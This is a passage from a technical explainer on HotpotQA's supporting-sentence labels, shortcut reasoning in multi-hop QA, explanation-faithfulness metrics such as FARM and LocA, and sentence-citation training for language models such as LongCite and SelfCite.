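Suppose a model answers "the band Malfunkshun" and selects four sentences, three of which are among the five marked ones. The scoring program ignores "the", so one of the two remaining words is correct. Answer precision is 1/2 and answer recall is 1. Sentence precision is 3/4 and sentence recall is 3/5. Joint precision is therefore 0.375, joint recall is 0.6, and joint F1 is 0.46, although the answer and the sentences each have an F1 of 0.67. If the answer had no word in common with the correct one, joint F1 would be zero regardless of which sentences the model selected.

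The program computes this for every question and averages the results, which are usually reported as a score out of 100. On the development set, the baseline had an F1 of 58.28 for answers, 66.66 for supporting sentences and 40.86 jointly. The original crowd workers had a joint F1 of 82.55 on the 1,000 questions used to measure agreement.

### What the sentence labels added

Yang and colleagues also trained the network without the sentence labels, and tried giving it less text to read:

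| Text given to the model | Sentence labels in training | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs | No | 56.19 |
| All ten paragraphs | Yes | 58.28 |
| The two original paragraphs | Yes | 63.58 |
| The supporting sentences only | Yes | 66.98 |

Training on the labels raised the score by 2.09 points. For comparison, also leaving out 18,089 easy training questions, most of which need only one paragraph, lowered the score by a further 1.07 points.

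The 66.98 in the last row measures how well the model answers when it reads only the supporting sentences, which people have already found for the test questions. Yang and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the most that sentence supervision could achieve, and infer that their way of using the labels is probably far from the best. But sentence supervision changes only the model's training, and in the first two rows the model reads the same ten paragraphs at test time. Removing the eight distractor paragraphs accounts for 5.3 points of the last row's improvement over 58.28, and removing the unmarked sentences in the other two paragraphs accounts for 3.4.

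A model that has never trained on sentence labels also answers better when it is given only the supporting sentences. In *Bactrainus*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, before doing any training of their own. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had an answer F1 of 57.20 on all the paragraphs, 72.44 on the two relevant ones and 74.52 on the supporting sentences. The larger model, with 70 billion, scored 58.61, 79.23 and 80.04. With all the distractors present, the larger model scored only 1.41 points higher, despite being almost nine times the size.

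A select-then-predict system could reach the score on supporting sentences if it selected perfectly. Whether a real selector gets close to that score is a separate question from how much the labels improve a model that reads everything.

### Later designs

HotpotQA scores rose quickly after 2018, and most of the new systems were trained on the sentence labels. The ablations in their papers, which remove one component at a time, suggest that the labels contributed little to the improvement.

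The baseline judges each sentence independently, but a sentence may look relevant only after the model has found another. For instance, the sentence about Wood's death gives a reason to look for Wood in other paragraphs. The Query Focused Extractor (QFE), introduced in *Answering while Summarizing* (Nishida et al., 2019), therefore picks sentences one at a time. Each choice depends on the earlier ones and on the question, and the model stops when it picks a dummy sentence that means "finished".

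QFE had an answer F1 of 68.7, against 58.3 for the original baseline. But when Nishida and colleagues reran the baseline with different settings, mainly vectors three times as long, it reached 67.3. Tuning therefore accounted for 9 of the 10.4 points, and the new extractor for 1.4. The extractor made a larger difference in identifying supporting sentences, raising F1 from 78.4 to 84.7. All the runs used the same sentence labels, so it is unclear whether the two-point gain that Yang and colleagues measured from the labels on a poorly tuned network would also appear on a better-tuned one.

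Nishida and colleagues also tried letting the answer layers use only the sentences that QFE had selected. Answer F1 fell from 68.7 to 63.6, because the answer can be in a sentence that QFE missed. On questions with five marked sentences, like the one about Malfunkshun, QFE found only about half of those sentences. So in 2019, using a trained selector did not bring the improvement that perfect selection had suggested was possible.

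*Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presents SAE, a system that removes whole paragraphs instead. A filter based on BERT keeps two of the ten paragraphs, and a second model predicts the answer and the supporting sentences from those. When the filter scored each paragraph separately, joint F1 was 59.33. Having it compare and rank the paragraphs raised this to 66.45. A graph network that passed information between related sentences accounted for only about 0.9 points.

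None of these comparisons removes the sentence labels. The filter also needs training labels, which Tu and colleagues derived from the answers and supporting sentences. But they could have gotten nearly the same labels without anyone marking sentences, because the relevant paragraphs are the two that the worker saw when writing the question.

*Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) tests its select-to-guide model with and without the sentence task. The model first filters paragraphs, then predicts the supporting sentences and hides the others from the layers that refine the answer. With the sentence task, 65.1% of its answers matched the reference answers exactly, compared with 64.1% without it. Removing the task also removes the predicted sentences that guide the answer layers, so the one-point difference includes any benefit from hiding the other sentences.

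Other changes helped at least as much. In a larger version of the model, replacing SAE's paragraph filter with a new one raised exact matches from 69.4% to 70.8%. Replacing BERT with ALBERT, a later and stronger pretrained network, raised them from 64.1% to 70.8%.

The benefit of sentence labels may depend on the number of training questions. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained one model with and without the sentence task on a small part of HotpotQA and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a larger dataset of the same type. The table includes their results with the two earlier comparisons.

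| Comparison | Training questions | Measure | Without sentence labels | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, HotpotQA | about 90,000 | Answer F1 | 56.19 | 58.28 | 2.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, HotpotQA | about 90,000 | Exact match | 64.1 | 65.1 | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, part of HotpotQA | 3,671 | Answer F1 | 66.43 | 69.03 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 167,454 | Answer F1 | 77.87 | 78.65 | 0.8 |

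The gain was largest with the fewest questions, as one would expect if the labels mainly help a model find what matters when it has few examples. But the evidence is thin, because Ho and colleagues' two datasets differ in more than size and the small one has only 917 questions for evaluation. Their model also reused a paragraph ranker that another team had trained to find paragraphs with supporting sentences, so even the runs without the sentence task used those labels indirectly. This may make the gains look smaller than they are.

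### Finding the sentences automatically

In sentiment analysis, automatic highlights had worked about as well as human ones. Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, also picked out sentences automatically, but for multi-hop questions. They treated the question and every sentence as points in a graph, and linked two sentences if they came from the same paragraph or named the same person, place or thing. A program then searched for chains of sentences that led from the question to the known answer, and kept either the shortest chain or the one that shared the most words with the question.

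These chains were used as labels to train an extractor, which learned to find chains without seeing the answer or building a graph. A separate BERT model then answered the questions using only the extracted sentences. Its answer F1 was 66.0 with the extractor's best chain and 70.3 with the top five chains combined and cut to five sentences. With the human-marked sentences, it was 75.4.

Chen and colleagues consider the chains about as effective as human annotations and suggest that the annotations may not be needed. The scores don't quite show this, because the 75.4 again comes from giving the model the marked sentences for the test questions. The five-point gap is therefore between an imperfect search for those sentences and a perfect one. Comparing the two kinds of label as training signals would require the same extractor trained on the human labels, which their comparison of extractors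 doesn't include.

The automatically extracted chains only partly matched the sentences humans had marked (an F1 of 63.9), but people were about as confident answering from the chains as from the human-marked sentences. A version built on RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, reached 74.11 on the test set. The larger version of SAE, which also used RoBERTa but trained on the human labels, scored 79.62. The labels may explain some of that difference, but the two systems also differ in many other ways.

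The result shows that a program can produce usable sentence labels from the answers alone, with no human annotation beyond what the end task already requires.

### From sentences to facts

A supporting sentence can contain more than the answer needs. In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) point out that the first sentence marked in the Malfunkshun example states both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. They say only the second fact is part of the reasoning. A model that selects the sentence gets full credit whichever fact it used.

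They therefore collected derivations, which are short lists of facts, each relating two things. A derivation for this question might include "Andrew Wood / is lead singer of / Malfunkshun" and "Andrew Wood / is a member of / Mother Love Bone". Annotators can state facts that no single sentence spells out. For example, the band's name isn't in the sentence that calls Wood the lead singer, so a reader has to get it from the sentence before.

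Only 45 of 256 crowd workers passed the qualification test. For each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions, three of those who passed each wrote a derivation, at 30 cents apiece, for a total of 13,764. Other workers then saw only a question and a derivation. In 95.2% of cases, the majority judged that they could answer the question, though individual workers often disagreed.

A question usually has more than one good derivation. New derivations by qualified workers had an F1 of 69.0 against a single reference and 75.6 against the best match among three. Two simple programs did much worse at stating the right facts, even though they were given the supporting sentences. One extracted every relation in those sentences and scored 16.5, and the other extracted only the main statement of each sentence and scored 55.4.

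Ho and colleagues used these derivations as a training task on the same 3,671 questions. Answer F1 rose from 66.43 to 69.08, about as much as with sentence labels, and using both gave 69.44. But the model produced the complete set of facts correctly for only 6.5% of questions, compared with 75% for the complete set of sentences. An explanation task can apparently improve the end task even if the model never learns to explain well, so a rise in answer accuracy is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

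### Uses with language models

Developers can still train language models on the sentence labels directly. Barati and colleagues trained one copy of the smaller Llama model to select sentences and another to answer from them. The pair reached an answer F1 of 85.41, against 83.31 for a single copy that produced the sentences and the answer together. With perfect selections, the answering model would have scored 86.46, only about a point more than with the trained selector. QFE's answers, by contrast, got worse when they depended on its selections. But these results come from single runs on the development set, and none was trained without the sentence labels.

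A newer use is training search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different searches and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the answer, as in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses HotpotQA but ignores the sentence labels. This reward gives an agent no credit for a good search that ends in a wrong answer.

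*SEEDS* (2026) adds a bonus, only during training, for opening documents whose titles match those of the articles containing the supporting sentences. In the Radiohead example, the agent would earn credit for opening the band's article, even though Yorke's date of birth is elsewhere. *GRASP* (2026) also rewards agents for finding the right titles, and counts several supporting sentences from one article as a single item.

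Both methods discard the choice of sentences and keep only the choice of articles. The chosen articles are nearly always the two whose paragraphs the question writer saw, so the workers' marking adds little to this reward. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) uses no workers. A language model writes questions about chains of linked documents, and each chain serves as the evidence label for its question. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) also uses language models to generate training data for picking out supporting sentences, a task closely related to citing sources.

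The human-labeled supporting sentences remain useful for evaluation. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) prompts language models to score each HotpotQA sentence from 0 to 1 for its usefulness as support, and *XHotpotQA* (2026) keeps the sentence labels in a mixed-language version of the dataset. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) counts an agent's response as an exact match only if both the answer and the complete set of evidence are right. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) automatically generates training environments for AI research agents, including one where the agent has to build a system that predicts both HotpotQA answers and supporting sentences.

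Scoring both the answer and the supporting sentences can show when one improves and the other gets worse. *Compiled Memory* (2026) improved GPT-4o's instructions using lessons from earlier attempts at HotpotQA. When the lessons covered only how to reach the answer, answer F1 rose but sentence F1 fell. *Compiled Memory* then required lessons about both, and told the model that a better answer with worse supporting sentences was not an improvement.

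## Whether HotpotQA's supporting sentences show how the model answered

A HotpotQA system outputs an answer and a list of supporting sentences. In the baseline's shared-encoder design, nothing makes the answer depend on the selected sentences, so they may not be the system's reasons, though a user would naturally read them that way.

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a reserve in the Congo. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find "pygmy chimpanzee" by looking for an animal with a former name, without using the reserve. Its sentence classifier can still select the sentence about the reserve, because the paragraph containing it shares the word "Lomako"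 with the question. If the answer and the selected sentences both match the labels, joint F1 is 1. A user would then wrongly conclude that the model went from the reserve to the bonobo to the old name.

### Answering from one paragraph

Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 development and test questions by hand and estimated that one paragraph was enough to answer about 6% of them. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019), the source of the bonobo question, reports a much larger problem. Min, Wallace and colleagues built a BERT model that can't combine paragraphs because it reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it gives an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model had an answer F1 of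 67.08 on the development set, when the best published systems scored just under 70 on the test set.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions, which link two paragraphs through a shared person, place or thing:

| What the question requires | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because no distractor offers a rival answer of the right kind | 35% |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
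| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% |
| Unclear, because the labelled answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

The bonobo question belongs in the second row. For the third row, Min and colleagues give a question that asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, so a reader can answer without the shipbuilding detail. Yang and colleagues looked at the reasoning a question calls for, not at how little a reader needs to answer it, as Min and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues were probably counting mainly questions like those in the fourth row, which would explain most of the gap between the estimates.

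People can also answer many bridge questions without seeing both relevant paragraphs. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions with an F1 of 87.37 when they saw all ten paragraphs. Other students, who did not see one of the two relevant paragraphs, still scored 82.06. The BERT model scored 52.13 even when it saw only five words of each question, starting from the question word. For the bonobo question, those words are "What is the former name". Shortcuts worked less well on comparison questions, and the model did little better than chance on those that need both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

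Harder distractors helped only partly. Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with paragraphs that their model wrongly predicted would contain the answer, and its F1 fell to 46.84. After retraining on distractors of this kind, the model reached 60.10 while still reading one paragraph at a time.

### Planting a false lead

The single-paragraph model shows that shortcuts exist, but a model that reads all ten paragraphs might not take them. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) tested this by adding paragraphs that would mislead only a model that takes shortcuts.

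One of Jiang and Bansal's questions asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", is in the paragraph about Peter Schmeichel. A program copied that paragraph, changed the answer to "World's Best Defender" and replaced Schmeichel's name with the title of an unrelated article. The original answer is still the only correct one, because the copy is no longer about Kasper's father. But a model that only looks for an IFFHS vote in 1992 will find two possible answers. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which the false answer was also valid.

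They tested the HotpotQA baseline and their own two-step model, which focuses on different parts of the question in turn and learns to find the entity that links the paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | Sentence labels | Ordinary paragraphs | False paragraphs added | False paragraphs added, after training on some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
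| Baseline | No | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Baseline | Yes | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | No | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step | Yes | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

Sentence labels raised the baseline's ordinary score by less than a point, but they raised its score by more than seven points when there were false paragraphs. So the labels changed how the baseline found its answers. Jiang and Bansal attribute this to the labels requiring the model to find the evidence for the first step as well as the answer. By contrast, highlight training made the select-then-predict models described earlier more vulnerable to misleading sentences. The benefit isn't reliable here either, since the labels slightly hurt the two-step model until its training included false paragraphs. Even with labels, the baseline still lost nine points when there were false paragraphs, so it was getting some of its correct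 answers through shortcuts.

### Finding each sentence separately

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, measured how much of its score a model could get by disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the two paragraphs. They ran the model twice on each question. For the bonobo question, one run would leave out the paragraph about the reserve and the other would leave out the paragraph about the bonobo. They then kept the more confident of the two answers and pooled the sentences selected in each run. If the combined output was correct, the model did not need to connect the paragraphs, because it never saw them together.

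They applied this to XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, after training it on HotpotQA. Its answer F1 was 71.9, of which only 17.5 points depended on seeing both paragraphs. A much simpler recurrent network scored 60.2, with about the same number of points depending on both paragraphs. Most of XLNet's improvement over the simpler network was therefore in disconnected reasoning.

Models can also score well on supporting sentences without connecting them. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet for the split task, it reached a sentence F1 of 75.7 without seeing the two paragraphs together, about nine-tenths of the 83.9 it reached in normal use. A model can match one sentence to the part of the question about the reserve and another to the part about a former name, then list both. A high sentence score is thus weak evidence that the model connected the sentences, let alone that its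 answer depended on them.

The split test is somewhat like an erasure test on a whole paragraph, and it has a similar weakness because a model may behave differently when a paragraph is missing. Trivedi and colleagues briefly trained the model on 1% or 5% of the split questions to let it adapt to such inputs, and the results hardly changed. The test would also wrongly count a model's reasoning as disconnected if the model had already learned that the reserve protects bonobos and made the connection without the paragraph.

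As a remedy, they turned each question into three. One version includes both relevant paragraphs, and the other two each leave one out. The model must say whether it has enough information, and it gets credit only if it is right on all three. This lowered the answer F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. Crowd workers found that a distractor could substitute for the missing paragraph in only 2 of 115 questions, so distractors rarely make the test unfair.

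### Tying the answer to the sentences

In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) found that two HotpotQA models sometimes gave explanations that did not fit their answers. One question was about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The model correctly answered 900,000 km². It cited the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about Ghanzi's size, but left out the sentence with the desert's area. This output has a joint F1 of 0.5, even though a user could not check the answer from the explanation.

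They proposed two scores that compare the explanation with the model's own answer instead of with human labels. The fact-removal score, FARM, is a type of erasure test. It removes up to $k$ of the sentences that the model cited and records the share of answers that change, $c_{\text{rel}}$. It then does the same with sentences that the model did not cite, which gives $c_{\text{irr}}$:

$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}$$

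The answer-location score, LocA, checks whether the answer appears in the cited sentences. With $I$ answers inside them, $O$ outside and $A$ answers in total,

$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Schuff and colleagues also tried two ways to strengthen the link between the answer and the explanation. Their Select & Forget model chooses sentences, sets the vectors for all the others to zero, and answers from the remaining vectors. The other method keeps the usual design but adds a penalty to the loss that depends on whether the answer and the explanation are each right. The table compares both methods with an improved version of the HotpotQA baseline when up to four sentences are removed at a time.

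| Model | Answer F1 | Sentence F1 | Answers changed by removing cited sentences | Answers changed by removing uncited sentences | Answers outside cited sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved baseline | 63.8 | 79.3 | 77.1% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Select & Forget | 60.0 | 80.1 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Penalty | 63.6 | 75.6 | 81.7% | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Both | 60.6 | 77.5 | 84.6% | 10.4% | 1.0% |

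Select & Forget nearly eliminates answers from uncited sentences, but lowers answer F1 by 3.8 points. The penalty barely lowers answer accuracy, but it works partly by making the model cite more sentences. Recall of the marked sentences rose from 85% to 93%, while precision fell from 78% to 67%. A model that cites more sentences is more likely to include the one containing its answer, and a model that cited every sentence would always include it.

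Even Select & Forget doesn't fully isolate the answer from the unselected text. The network reads all the paragraphs before it discards any sentences, so the vectors it keeps can carry information from the discarded sentences. Removing uncited sentences still changed 13.9% of its answers, either for this reason or because the model then selected different sentences. Using separate models to select sentences and to answer, like the pair of Llama models described earlier, would keep the discarded text out of the answering model's input but wouldn't show why the selector chose the sentences it did.

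FARM can also give a model credit for citing a sentence it didn't use. These models copy most answers from the text, so removing the sentence that contains the answer usually changes the model's answer. A model that took the bonobo shortcut would lose its answer when FARM removed both cited sentences, so it would get full credit for citing the sentence about the reserve. A test could detect the shortcut only by removing just the sentence about the reserve.

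### What people get from the explanations

Schuff and colleagues then had 40 people judge whether answers were correct. Each person saw 25 questions with either a single system's answers and explanations or the human labels. Compared with the improved baseline, the share of correct judgments was 10.8% higher with the penalty and 9.2% higher with Select & Forget. People also accepted 6.4% and 9.3% fewer wrong answers, respectively.

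The baseline had the highest answer F1 and joint F1, but people accepted the most wrong answers from it, so choosing a model by these usual scores would have been a mistake. FARM (with four removals) and LocA correctly ranked the three models by how often people accepted their wrong answers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ranking of three models has a one in six chance of being correct.

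*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger study of ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Five crowd workers rated each system, for a total of 75 workers. Among other things, they rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the model had reached it.

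Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5 on Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely. Joint F1, which determines the leaderboard ranking, correlated moderately with how well people felt they understood the model. A factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, grouped the answer scores with people's ratings of correctness. But it grouped the scores for supporting sentences with joint F1 and no human ratings. The ratings of explanations varied more closely with LocA and with joint precision and recall.

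Joint F1 also seemed to become less informative as developers competed on it. Its correlation with the ratings fell over successive 12-month windows, from moderately positive to weak or negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just ten real systems over the whole period and each window contains few of them.

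The workers couldn't see inside the systems, and the study assumes that the explanations are faithful, so its results are about usefulness and plausibility rather than faithfulness. They still weaken the case for sentence F1, which provides little evidence about faithfulness and is also a poor guide to what people find helpful.

### Questions built to block shortcuts

Researchers can also change the dataset so that shortcuts fail. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built about 25,000 questions by chaining simpler ones from existing datasets. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before joining two questions, they hid the linking name in the second one and asked trained models to answer it. They discarded the pair if the models could still find the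 answer among ten paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test.

Each finished MuSiQue question has two to four steps and comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors contain answers to other simple questions, so they look like supporting paragraphs. A model that saw HotpotQA's paragraphs but not the question picked out the supporting ones with an F1 of 67.6. On MuSiQue it scored 0.0, but when the researchers drew MuSiQue's distractors from all of Wikipedia, it scored 66.4. HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs evidently look different from its distractors, and a system can score well at identifying them for reasons unrelated to the question.

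A model that answers from one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue, and the best score from disconnected reasoning fell from 68.8 to 37.8. But MuSiQue is also harder. The same type of model scored only 47.3 on it when given all the paragraphs together, so disconnected reasoning could still reach most of that score. A stricter version of MuSiQue, which pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, does more to prevent these shortcuts. On the test set, the one-paragraph model's score dropped from 35.7 to 2.3 with the stricter version, while the score of a model that reads several paragraphs dropped from 52.3 to 34.8.

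MuSiQue makes a correct answer better evidence that the model followed the steps. But it doesn't make any model's citations depend on its answer, or its answer depend on its citations, and it reveals little about wrong answers. As *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes, its labels are supporting paragraphs, the simpler questions and their answers, so it has no sentence labels. With the intermediate answers, a model can instead split the question, answer each part and insert the result into the next, so its final answer depends on the earlier ones. The best version of this design scored 49.8, slightly ahead of the models that answer in one step, but people scored 78.0.

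### Tests on language models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained language models to list the supporting documents before reasoning and answering. Their method, CRAFT, uses reinforcement learning with rewards for answering correctly, listing the labelled documents and passing checks by a second language model, the judge. The judge checks that the reasoning follows the model's plan, cites only the listed documents, agrees with them and leads to the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, answer F1 rose from 71.6 to 78.9 on HotpotQA and from 48.0 to 63.0 on MuSiQue. The share of outputs that the judge rated faithful rose from 83% to 96% on HotpotQA and from 58% to 84% on MuSiQue.

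So asking for well-supported reasoning needn't lower accuracy, although it did for Select & Forget. But "faithful" here means that the written parts are consistent with one another and with the documents. A model that guessed "pygmy chimpanzee" from the only paragraph about an animal could still write a correct account of the reserve and pass every check. The same judge also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts.

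Language models can take another shortcut by recalling the answer from training without using the documents. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes research on questions that a model may answer through a direct association between the first and last entities. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed those associations.

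*Omanic* (2026) therefore looks at the intermediate steps. Each of its 967 expert-reviewed questions has four steps with known answers, so researchers can see where a model's reasoning fails. Errors carried forward, and later steps had consistently higher error rates. Writing out the reasoning helped less when the model lacked the facts. Step-by-step answers can show when a model reached the right answer through a wrong step, but a model could get every step right and still take the final answer from memory.

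Moving the documents around gives more direct evidence of what a model uses. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tests five language models on the MuSiQue and NeoQA datasets, with the relevant documents at different positions among 18. Accuracy fell to the level expected for the relevant document in the worst position, which suggests that the models needed all of the relevant documents. Telling a model where to look raised accuracy by up to 11.49% when the relevant documents were in poor positions. Models that reason at length before answering did about as well with all the irrelevant documents included as with only the relevant ones.

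## Sentence citations in answers from language models

HotpotQA systems give one list of supporting sentences for a short answer. A language model that writes a longer answer can cite, by number, the source sentences that support each statement. Developers can train a model to do this with labels much like HotpotQA's, except that each list of sentences belongs to one statement rather than to the whole answer.

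*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an early example from DeepMind. GopherCite wrote an answer and a supporting quote as a single piece of text, and the software restricted the quote to exact wording from the source. Human raters judged whether the answers were plausible and whether the quotes supported them, and DeepMind trained the model on the raters' preferences. Later projects replaced the raters with language models, or with the trained model's own probabilities.

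### LongCite's automated labels

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, wanted models to cite individual sentences in documents of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They used GLM-4, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to make the training examples in four steps:

1. GLM-4 reads a document, writes a question about it and answers the question without citing anything.
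2. A search program splits the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to look for related chunks, keeping about 40 in total. GLM-4 reads these, divides the answer into statements and notes which chunks support each one.
3. GLM-4 rereads each cited chunk with the text on either side and picks out the supporting sentences, usually as a range such as 6–8. It can also reply that the chunk contains nothing relevant.
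4. A filter discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, because GLM-4 may have answered from memory.

From 50,000 documents in English and Chinese, including books, academic papers and code, this produced 44,600 examples.

The citations come last because models tend to answer worse when they have to cite as they write. GPT-4o's answers, for instance, scored 78.2 out of 100 without citations and 69.4 with them. But because of this order, the labels record which sentences support a finished answer, not which ones GLM-4 relied on to write it.

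Zhang and colleagues trained two open models on these examples, with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the citations. Recall depends on whether the cited sentences support each statement fully, partly or not at all, and precision is the share of citations that give at least partial support. The smaller model had a citation F1 of 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 65.8 for the pipeline that made the labels. GPT-4o's grades agreed with human ones for 75% of recall judgments and 89% of precision judgments.

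### Whether citation training improves the answers

To see how the citations affected the answers, Zhang and colleagues trained copies of both models on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. GPT-4o graded the answers for correctness.

| Test set | 8B, no citations | 8B, citations | 9B, no citations | 9B, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user requests | 68.6 | 69.0 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
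| Questions on one document | 83.6 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| HotpotQA | 69.0 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| Chinese web search | 62.3 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Summaries of government reports | 54.4 | 63.0 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| Average | 67.6 | 71.7 | 65.6 | 70.4 |

Citation training raised every score, most of all for summaries. Excluding summaries, the average gain is about 3 points for each model. After comparing answers by hand, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sentence numbers help a model keep track of which parts of the document it has covered, whereas the copies trained without citations drew mostly on the beginning. This explanation fits the large gain on summaries, but they illustrate it with only three cases. The gain may also be smaller than the table shows. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated the 8-billion-parameter model again in *SelfCite*, and its answers averaged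 69.6, only 2 points above the copy trained without citations.

Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to answer questions from document images and mark the regions that support its answers. Without the citation rewards, answer accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. *REFACT* (2026) also reports that training on reasoning with citations works better than training on answers alone, although some of that benefit may come from the reasoning, which a stronger model wrote. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research answers, switching off the citation reward partway through training made little difference to the average score (61.2 without it and 60.6 with it).

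A model can answer correctly and still cite poorly. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to cite table cells as they reason. Without the reward for faithfulness, one model answered about as accurately as before and still cited real cells, but its faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. *RSAT* describes the resulting citations as essentially random.

### SelfCite's reward

Chuang and colleagues wanted to improve citations without labels from people or from a stronger model, so they used the model's own probabilities. Let $p(r \mid C)$ be the probability that the model writes statement $r$ after reading document $C$. Let $E$ be the cited sentences and $C \setminus E$ the document without them. Their reward combines logarithmic versions of the two erasure measures. The first corresponds to comprehensiveness:

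$$\text{drop}(E) = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The second is sufficiency with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

$$\text{hold}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is their sum, in which the full-document term cancels out:

$$\text{reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose that a kettle's manual contains these three sentences, among others:

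- (1) The warranty covers the heating element for three years.
- (2) It covers all other parts for one year.
- (3) Customers can register their kettle online.

The model generates the sentence "The heating element has a three-year warranty and the other parts have one year," which has a probability of 0.60 given the full manual. The table compares three possible citations, using invented probabilities and their natural logarithms.

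| Cited sentences | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 2.30 | −2.48 | −0.18 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 3.40 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 3.40 | 0.05 | 3.45 |

The reward is highest for the correct pair. Citing only the first sentence earns a low reward because that sentence doesn't mention the other parts. But adding the irrelevant third sentence lowers the reward by only 0.05, and citing the entire manual would earn 3.40 if the statement had a probability of 0.02 with no text. The reward therefore needs a separate limit on length, and Chuang and colleagues exclude most citations of more than 384 tokens.

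They used the reward in two ways. In the first, which needs no training, the model sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. In the second, they trained the model on 2,000 pairs of documents and questions to prefer these selected citations to its original ones. The two versions of each answer differed only in their citations.

The selected citations tended to be longer, so the model could have learned just to write longer citations. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter, rejected citations with random nearby sentences. Without this padding, the average citation grew from 83.5 tokens to 152.9. Citation F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 71.5 with the padding but fell to 60.5 without it.

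Across all five test sets, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1 with both. Answer correctness hardly changed, from 69.6 before training to 69.8 after. A commercial citation service from Anthropic, which used a much larger model, had a citation F1 of 81.3.

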